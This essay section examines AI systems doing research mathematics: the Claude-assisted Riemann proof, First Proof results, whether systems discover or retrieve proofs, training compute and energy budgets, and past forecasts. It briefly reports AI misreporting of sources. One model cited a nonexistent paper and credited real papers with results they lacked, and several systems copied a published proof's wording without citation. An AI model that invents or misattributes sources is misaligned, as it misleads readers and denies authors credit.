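*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a short note in which Alpöge described who did what. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at a given point. For example, (*x* − 1)² is zero twice over at *x* = 1, and one sign of this is that its derivative, 2(*x* − 1), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

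Alpöge mainly contributed the direction of the work. Two very different ideas appeared together in a simplified version of the problem. He wanted to combine them, and he guided the search to the right full-scale equivalent. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain would imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √*X* links for a sum over prime powers up to *X*, or 1,000 links when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and writes that there were tens like it. Near the end, he says, "Claude far outpaced me".

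Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who worked with the model for months, rather than simply asking it for a proof. Alpöge's note supports this account but doesn't show that his guidance was necessary, since nobody has reported giving the same model the same time without him. Still, First Proof and the single-prompt results are better evidence of what a system can do unaided.

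### Mathematics without a body

All of these systems worked in text or code. The First Proof systems, for instance, received their problems in LaTeX and had to answer in it. The progress these systems made suggests that research mathematics doesn't require hands, eyes or experience of the physical world.

A lack of senses might matter most in geometry, since Thurston and many others have described thinking in pictures. Yet in August 2026 Alpöge announced a proof, written with Claude, that settles whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, as Quanta Magazine reported. Such a structure is roughly a consistent way to use complex numbers as coordinates on every part of the sphere. Nobody can see a six-dimensional sphere, so human geometers also depend on algebra and analogy here. The only First Proof problem that no system solved was also geometric, but three systems solved another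 geometry problem, and two problems are too few to show a pattern.

The people who wrote the training text had a sense of space that may well have shaped the notation and concepts of mathematics, but a new learner could still get what it needed from their writing. Some of these models also train on images, so their results are weaker evidence about learning from text alone. Still, like Patel's example of blind people, the results suggest that sensory data is not the main source of mathematical ability.

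We can infer much less from these results about how much text is necessary. The developers trained their models on an open-ended supply of text and practice, and they have not published results for the same models trained on less. Feng and colleagues think that a shortage of relevant training data explains why models have only a superficial understanding of advanced subjects. If they are right, a small corpus might need to be unusually rich in advanced mathematics, as the research literature is.

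Some systems can also look things up while they work. Without web access, Aletheia's underlying model answered a question about knots by citing a paper that did not exist. Web access alone did not solve the problem, so Feng and colleagues trained the model extensively to use search. The trained model rarely invented papers, but it still credited real ones with results they did not contain.

A system restricted to a bounded corpus can still use search if it searches only that corpus. A system trained on the published literature could keep a searchable copy, so it would have less to memorize, which might help a small model such as Limite. Searching the open web would break the restriction because the web contains everything the experiment is meant to exclude.

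### Discovery or retrieval

A rival explanation is that the systems mostly retrieve known results. Models are trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so a proof that looks original may already exist in a forgotten paper. For example, Aletheia appeared to solve a problem that Erdős had posed in 1980, but the problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection exam for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues left it out of their count.

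Using unpublished problems rules out this kind of copying, but a closely related proof may still be in print. Richard Schwartz contributed a First Proof problem that resembled one he had already solved and published. Three systems solved the new problem, all by translating his older proof into the new setting. Several solutions borrowed Schwartz's wording, terms and labels without citing his paper, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. In general, the systems did best on problems similar in structure to something already in the literature.

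On three problems, the systems found arguments that differed from the human ones, so translation of this kind doesn't account for all the results. One of these arguments, in the theory of stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems subject to random disturbances, impressed the referees with its new approach. A model that only looked up proofs would be unlikely to find a different proof of a theorem whose first proof was still unpublished.

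Long-standing famous problems provide a different kind of evidence, because a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not go unnoticed for decades, as a solution to a minor Erdős question easily could. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared an unfinished 900-page manuscript on the hypothesis with colleagues some months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz says the manuscript takes a distinct approach and still has problems to fix, so it does not look like a hidden source.

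An unpublished idea can also reach a system through the people who run it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can predict infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. A hint about which method is promising can save months of work, and searching the literature for a finished proof would not reveal it.

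The remaining part of the retrieval explanation, that models assemble proofs largely from known parts, seems correct. Leech and colleagues report that the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Aletheia worked out the eigenweights with techniques standard in another field. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof lists the published theorems that the proof relies on, and Alpöge says it contains "an astounding amount of mathematics". Human researchers also build on known results, though few know so many fields.

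Most of the ideas used in these proofs are in published papers, so a system trained on a bounded corpus that included those papers would have access to them. It would still have to learn how to combine these ideas, and current systems appear to get much of that skill from practice.

### Choosing questions and building theory

People chose nearly all of these problems. Mathematicians posed the Erdős questions and the First Proof lemmas, and Alpöge decided to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks matters at least as much as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can find them.

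On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Before that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao had urged mathematicians to be more aware of their subject's broader goals, including those that computers can't efficiently achieve (Simons Foundation, *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference*, 2026).

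Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that someone had found new ideas useful elsewhere, because people could rarely solve one without them. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A machine that can search faster and handle longer arguments than people can might solve such a problem without producing either.

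Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* takes its title from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book. The library would hold a correct proof of every theorem whose proof fits in a book, but it would be useless to mathematicians because they could not tell which books to open or which theorems were worth knowing. Lean could help them reject the false proofs, but they would still have a vast number of correct proofs of pointless theorems.

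The first form of the Riemann proof had some of the library's drawbacks. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that a proof that passes Lean's checks is very likely to be right. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Kontorovich answered "Not yet" when asked, in effect, whether that meant understanding it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still leaves thirteen intermediate claims to be proved in ordinary language. The paper on the six-sphere was written in English, which should have made it easier to approach, but Abouzaid called it "so poorly written" in Quanta's report.

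The proof is already becoming easier to read. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version for human readers of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Marcus had objected two days after the proof's release that nobody had yet drawn any general lessons from it, but that was far too soon to expect any.

Another result from OpenAI's October release, which mathematicians have had longer to study, shows that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would have been zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function, and would have greatly disturbed the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon began racing to simplify the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a version that Tao called "particularly elegant". Green had worked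 it out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI models to develop Green's version into a three-page proof.

People can learn from a three-page proof and use it elsewhere. The short proof suggests that the model had found a compact idea, even if the model's first account of it was much harder to follow. The simplification also shows that AI can help people understand mathematics as well as prove results. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another version, rarely reads AI papers directly. Kerr instead asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details, and returns with questions when stuck.

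Mathematicians usually judge a concept by whether others find a use for it. By that test, the best evidence that an AI system has introduced a useful concept is Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof, as reported by Mowshowitz. It begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced the "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with the finished proof. Within those six weeks, a mathematician at a rival company, working with a different model, had apparently taken up a device from OpenAI's release and built on it.

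It is still a modest example of theory-building, because the device extends Stepanov's existing method, which people had long hoped to carry over to whole numbers. In Benson-Tilsen's harder case, which would look quite different, a system invents one layer of concepts and then builds further layers on top. That would also take longer to recognize, because mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new theory is worth having.

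The literature contains some information about which concepts are worth having, because it records which definitions later mathematicians adopted and which they abandoned. A model could learn from this record to predict which new definitions will last. It would be learning the taste of past mathematicians, which is probably a good guide to the next lemma or conjecture in an established field but may be a poor guide to a theory that changes what mathematicians consider interesting.

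## What it would cost in compute and energy

Developers seldom publish how much compute and energy they used to train the systems behind these results. But anyone who knows a model's size and the number of tokens it trained on can estimate the compute, and from that the electricity.

### From tokens to electricity

The usual rule for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the total in FLOP, *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and training tokens as before, and every pass over the same text counts towards *D*. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how the penalty would change if each parameter changed. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more FLOP per parameter, because the program has to trace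 the effect of every intermediate result as well. A finished model that is only writing skips the backward step, so it needs about 2 × *N* FLOP per token.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the active parameters. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds little compute for short passages but can add tens of percent for attempts at long proofs.

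Converting FLOP to electricity takes a few assumptions about hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, is a reasonable assumption. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server, the network and the cooling brings this to roughly 1.3 kilowatts. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

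10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 90 gigawatt-hours

Ninety gigawatt-hours would supply about 8,600 average American homes for a year, at about 10.5 megawatt-hours each. At this computing efficiency, one megawatt-hour powers about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero started, provides a check on the assumed speed. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is within 20% of the assumed speed, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

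### Known training runs

| Training run | Compute | Electricity at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B, without practice or teachers | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.5 megawatt-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 gigawatt-hours |
| Qwen3-32B, pretraining | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 gigawatt-hours |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 gigawatt-hours |

By this estimate, training Limite used about as much electricity as an American home uses in two months. The true figure is probably higher, because small models tend to use chips less efficiently, but still tiny by industry standards. Prignano and colleagues trained the model on 48 H100s, which could have finished training in about a day at the assumed speed.

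The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers usually keep such figures secret. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes the article's further statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

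Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally guessed higher, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, for example, had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 8-bit numbers for the original Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, he lowered this estimate but pointed out that Anthropic said only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The Claude models that have done research mathematics may therefore have used more compute than the limit in the table.

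### The brain's budget

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over the first 25 years of life, roughly the time it takes to finish a doctorate, that comes to

20 watts × 25 years ≈ 4.4 megawatt-hours

This is about three times the estimate for Limite and a twenty-thousandth of the energy needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of it is used for things other than mathematics. The 9,000 hours of practice and 4,000 hours of lessons, lectures and discussions estimated earlier for a mathematician's education account for only 260 kilowatt-hours.

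The brain's computation is far harder to estimate than its energy use. Joseph Carlsmith estimated it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the number of signals that pass between brain cells, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second, by the 1 to 100 FLOP assumed to be needed to imitate the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

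Over 25 years, a brain running at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would perform 8 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end is about five times Limite's training compute, and the high end is close to Anthropic's 10²⁶. This range is wide enough to fit nearly any view of how efficient current training is. To match a brain, an H100 system would need about 33 watts at the low estimate, hardly more than the brain itself uses, and 325 kilowatts at the high one.

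These figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough to imitate a brain. A machine that learned in a different way could need more or less. The estimates also don't cover how to write the software.

### An estimate for a bounded corpus

Suppose a developer starts with 100 billion tokens, roughly the whole published literature, and expands this tenfold by repeating the text and having the model write more text about it. Suppose also that the model has 100 billion parameters, twice what Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would recommend for a trillion tokens. Pretraining would then take

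6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 540 megawatt-hours. A thousand H100s would finish in 17 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour they would cost about $830,000, of which electricity would be only a small part.

Preparing the text would add little compute. A model with 10 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to transcribe the entire literature from scans into 100 billion tokens, which is a third of one percent of the compute for pretraining. Synthetic text takes more compute because the full-sized model has to write it. But writing takes 2 × *N* FLOP per token and training takes 6 × *N*, so even if the whole trillion tokens were synthetic, total compute would rise by only a third.

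Checked practice is much harder to budget for. The model has to write each attempt and then learn from it, which takes about 8 × *N* FLOP per token. The compute used for pretraining would therefore cover 750 billion tokens of practice, or 15 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. Giving the model 16 attempts at each of the 9.2 million theorems that Alexander and colleagues extracted from papers would take 7.4 trillion tokens and nearly ten times the compute of pretraining.

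Past systems offer little guidance on how much compute practice would take, because they differ so widely. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, its practice took about 0.25% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Limite made something like 190,000 attempts, judging by the batch sizes that Prignano and colleagues report. At 30,000 tokens each, those attempts would have taken about 3% of the compute in the table. By contrast, AlphaProof's practice took two or three times as much compute as its pretraining, if each of Google's chips did 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is a guess. Translating its problems into Lean took even more compute than the practice.

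None of these systems was built to reach research level from a fixed corpus, and one that was would probably need far more practice than R1-Zero or Limite. A range of 1 to 100 times the pretraining compute for practice seems wide enough to be useful. Including pretraining, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.1 to 55 gigawatt-hours. The upper end is still below the limit that Kaplan gave for most Claude models.

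The central case assumes that practice uses ten times as much compute as pretraining. The total is then 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use about 6 gigawatt-hours and cost about $9 million in rented compute. The next table changes one input at a time to show which assumptions matter most. Practice tokens stay at 7.5 trillion except in the row that varies them.

| Input | Range | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
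| Distinct text in the corpus | 70 to 160 billion tokens | 5.8 to 6.3 gigawatt-hours |
| Expansion by repetition and synthetic text | 4 to 30 times | 5.6 to 7.0 gigawatt-hours |
| Useful chip speed | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 4.8 to 12 gigawatt-hours |
| Practice | 0.75 to 75 trillion tokens | 1.1 to 55 gigawatt-hours |
| Parameters | 10 billion to 1 trillion | 0.6 to 60 gigawatt-hours |

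The total compute and energy depend mostly on model size and the amount of practice, partly because the plausible ranges for both are so wide. Nobody knows how large a model would have to be to learn research mathematics from this much text, or how many attempts it would need. A larger model uses more compute for every token in both pretraining and practice. The size of the literature is also hard to estimate, but it hardly affects the total.

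The methods that get the most out of scarce text would also take much more compute and energy than this pretraining plan. A scaled-up Kim ensemble of five 700-billion-parameter models, trained for ten passes over 100 billion tokens, would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 19 gigawatt-hours, before any practice. The Slowrun record used nearly 30,000 times the compute of one ordinary pass. Applying that ratio to a 5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80 gigawatt-hours.

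No experiment shows that any of these budgets would be enough. They are estimates for a plausible plan, which might fail however much compute it used. Practice could stall, as Limite's did on research questions, and more chips might not help. A cleverer method might also succeed with a small fraction of the central estimate. The estimates cover one successful run, but a real project would also use compute and energy on trial runs and failures. Prignano and colleagues, for example, continued their first two rounds of practice until the model's performance collapsed, then went back to earlier copies.

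### The cost of a result

Training happens once, but a system uses more compute for every problem it attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. These figures apply to OpenAI's standard procedure and exclude the proof about the zeta function, which the company produced separately and which probably took far more.

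The model made no reported progress on most of the 4,000 problems, and it made nearly 11 attempts for each result. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, each result took 11 to 215 million tokens, including the failures, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That would still be cheap compared with several months of a mathematician's salary.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company produced its Navier–Stokes proof with groups of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and exchange messages. The groups started on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the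 other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the start. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Both figures exceed the total for the standard October procedure, which is between 4 and 80 billion tokens if all 4,000 problems took the same number.

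The 10,000 agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens each, about as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for a whole October result. A person speaking without pause would need nearly 11 million hours to say all 130 billion tokens, or more than 5,000 years of full-time work. Much of this output must have been duplicated effort or false leads, so the total is a poor measure of how hard the problem was. The agents could also read a saved copy of the internet, which a system limited to a bounded corpus could not.

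OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which fits the executives' description. The central estimate for training on a bounded corpus is not much higher, at $9 million, so cost alone doesn't explain why no large developer is known to have tried it.

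The electricity depends on the size of the model, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose it has 500 billion active parameters. Each token then takes 10¹² FLOP to write. Chips usually work less efficiently when writing than when training, so a useful speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a fair guess. That makes 13 joules per token:

| Work | Tokens written | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| One October result | 1 to 20 million | 4 to 70 kilowatt-hours |
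| One October result, with its share of failures | 11 to 215 million | 40 to 780 kilowatt-hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 470 megawatt-hours |
| All the problems in the same effort | 300 billion | 1.1 gigawatt-hours |

These figures leave out the energy the model uses to read, which could be considerable when thousands of agents read each other's messages. A brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. By this estimate, a typical October result took as much energy as a mathematician's brain uses in between three months and four and a half years. The Navier–Stokes proof took as much energy as 2,700 brains use in a year.

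More computation during use can partly make up for less during training, and the reverse. AlphaProof's best score on past olympiad problems took 360,000 times as much computation per problem as its quickest search. A system trained on a bounded corpus might make up for weaker training by searching longer, provided it could identify a correct proof. But a developer who wants thousands of results would do better to train the system more.

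### Counting the teacher

Limite's 1.5 megawatt-hours exclude the energy used to train and run its teacher models. Its main teacher, VibeThinker-3B, used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the 26 billion tokens of solutions, or a tenth of Limite's own training compute. Training VibeThinker-3B took more compute than writing the solutions, and it also relied on other models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that they started with a Qwen coding model and trained it on solutions from larger models. They also used those larger models to label and check new problems, and an older VibeThinker to select the hard ones.

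How much of this to count depends on the question. A company that wants another small model, and can download the teachers for free, should count only the compute used to train the student and produce its lessons. But someone asking what it takes to get from text to mathematical skill should count every model in the chain, because the student could not have learned the same way without them. Each model should count once, even if it helped at several stages. Counted this way, Limite's total is more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-32B alone. Its electricity use rises from 1.5 megawatt-hours to more than 6 gigawatt-hours, about the same as the central estimate for a bounded corpus.

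One could also reasonably divide a teacher's compute and energy use among all its students and other users. This gives a fair estimate for each model in an industry where thousands of people use the same teacher. But it doesn't help with a bounded corpus, because the developer would have to train the first teacher from that corpus and supply all the compute and energy.

### How quickly the estimates will age

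Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. In 2012, a network called AlexNet set a new standard on a test of classifying photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less training compute, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Algorithmic progress in language models has been faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, and says the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the algorithmic gain at about sixfold a year. They combined many tests into a single scale of ability, then measured how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point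 on it. The result is sensitive to the choice of models, because a few, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, seem to have used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which makes the models that caught up with them look especially efficient.

The choice of rate soon makes a large difference to the central estimate of 6 gigawatt-hours, even if chips don't improve:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
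|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.5 gigawatt-hours | 2.1 gigawatt-hours | 1.2 gigawatt-hours |
| 3 times | 2.0 gigawatt-hours | 0.7 gigawatt-hours | 0.2 gigawatt-hours |
| 6 times | 1.0 gigawatt-hours | 0.17 gigawatt-hours | 0.03 gigawatt-hours |

At the fastest rate, the estimate would fall to the 4.4 megawatt-hours a brain uses by age 25 in about four years. At threefold a year, it would take six to seven years. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to bring a sudden drop of about this size, whereas these trends would reach it through many smaller improvements. The trends may not last that long. McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, and says that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, not just more computation.

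Training on a bounded corpus might benefit less than the sixfold figure suggests. Such estimates usually count as algorithmic progress anything that lets a later model do more with the same compute, including better training text and lessons from stronger models. A developer restricted to the mathematical literature can reorder and rewrite it, but can't replace it with better text or use another company's model as a teacher. Improvements in network design, chip use and methods of practice would still apply. If those account for only half of the sixfold gain on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed with a bounded corpus would fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

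## What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasts can also be evidence about how AI learns mathematics. Someone who expects AI to need decades to solve a famous problem usually has an obstacle in mind. If AI solves the problem within two years, either the obstacle was smaller than it looked or developers found a way around it.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

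Forecasters made some of their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

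| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

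Todd made the formal forecasts after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, and the FrontierMath estimate for the end of 2026 was out of date within five months. Todd also expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models came close to that more than three years early.

Todd's forecasts were too low partly because of how they were calculated. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but the forecasts were often halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Todd also thought in percentage points rather than proportions, though a rise from 10% to 20% is better compared with a rise from 2% to 4%. The best FrontierMath score was about 20% in April 2025 and 40% at the end of that year. Over the next eight months, a rise of another 20 points would have brought it to 60% and another doubling to 80%, but the actual score was higher than both.

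Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight. But models finished most of FrontierMath and began to solve well-known open problems within the same few months.

A few people foresaw something like this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". A reader of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* recalled a scenario that the writer L Rudolf L published in February 2025. In it, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely with AI, in 2025 or 2026, by using a huge amount of compute to search for proofs. L Rudolf L reasoned that mathematics has plenty of good data because anyone can check a proof. The scenario got the date roughly right but named the wrong company. It is weak evidence by itself, because it gave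 no probability and people tend to remember the scenarios that came true.

### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Daniel Litt posted a thread mocking exaggerated predictions about AI. The discussion led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who had led the study that corrected the Chinchilla formula. Litt bet that by early 2030 no AI system would be able to write papers on its own that were good enough, by 2025 standards, for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. A single lucky result would not count. The system would also have to produce papers for about $100,000 each, a rough estimate of the cost of a human-written one.

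Litt gave odds of three to one. At those odds, someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of losing expects to break even:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

In an interview with Epoch AI some months later, Litt still put the chance at about 25%, or perhaps a little higher. He predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium problems by itself in the next ten years, and gave about a 15% chance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would appear in that time, with or without AI. But in his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he wrote that he expected to lose the bet. On 10 August, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported that he had conceded, more than three years before the deadline.

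The prediction about Millennium problems also failed quickly, if OpenAI's agents count as having solved Navier–Stokes by themselves. OpenAI directed them, and Buckmaster alleges that there was a hint about the method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised even specialists. Litt (2025) asked in July 2025 whether an AI proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he added that some of the obstacles might soon disappear. The proof came sixteen months later. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked whether it would still take several more years.

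Litt was more accurate about where a proof would come from. He expected it to imitate a proof of the corresponding statement for curves, and Alpöge and Claude's proof did. He had André Weil's proof in mind, though, while they adapted Stepanov's.

By the time of the interview, Litt had come to think the bet was a poor test of whether AI had overtaken mathematicians. Some people write an *Annals* paper every year, he pointed out, and this doesn't make their colleagues redundant, because mathematicians are good at different things. He would have been more impressed by a new definition, an interesting conjecture or the beginnings of a theory, and the concession did not settle whether AI can produce those.

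### Hilton's four to eight years

Soon after the Olympiad results of July 2025, Hilton wrote that AI could plausibly become "vastly superhuman" at mathematics between 2029 and 2033. Hilton meant that a system could take any problem a human mathematician could solve in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. Hilton's main reason was that programs can check mathematics with little compute.

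No system is known to have reached this standard, but progress has been faster than the dates suggest. OpenAI's model fully solved 5.9% of about 4,000 open problems. This result is hard to compare with Hilton's definition because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 a mathematician could solve in ten years. If a mathematician could solve a third of them, which is only a guess, the model would have solved at most 18% of the problems that a system meeting Hilton's definition should be able to solve.

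Hilton also thought that progress might slow down for a year or two when developers ran out of human solutions to learn from, though he wouldn't have bet on it. There has been no visible slowdown. Developers may have found good ways to generate and check new problems, or the supply of human solutions may have lasted longer than Hilton feared. The developers' published results don't show which explanation is right.

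The second part of the forecast was that mathematics would come years before AI could do most office work. So far this looks right. Todd reports no large effects on employment or economic output, despite the progress in mathematics. Opinions differ on how long the gap will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which developers now report is happening, so later events may not be a fair test of the forecast.

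### Fortnow and Aaronson on P versus NP

In December 2025, Fortnow had doubts because there was no record of how mathematicians think. In the comments on *Learning the Mathematical Process*, a reader asked whether language models would settle the P versus NP problem within five years. Fortnow said no, because the problem had no good approach and AI was unlikely to find the new tools a proof would need.

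P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone with the data can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. To prove that P and NP are different, a mathematician would have to show that every efficient method fails, including methods that nobody has thought of.

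By November 2026 Fortnow had changed his mind about AI in general. In a 2022 article he had described a distant dream in which AI would fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he wrote that he had "failed to imagine" that AI would find the proofs themselves within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still expects no proof about P versus NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", as he wrote on the same blog on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

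Scott Aaronson, another specialist in the field, disagrees. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". His main reason was a group of new AI results showing that certain calculations cannot be done quickly. OpenAI had proved that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

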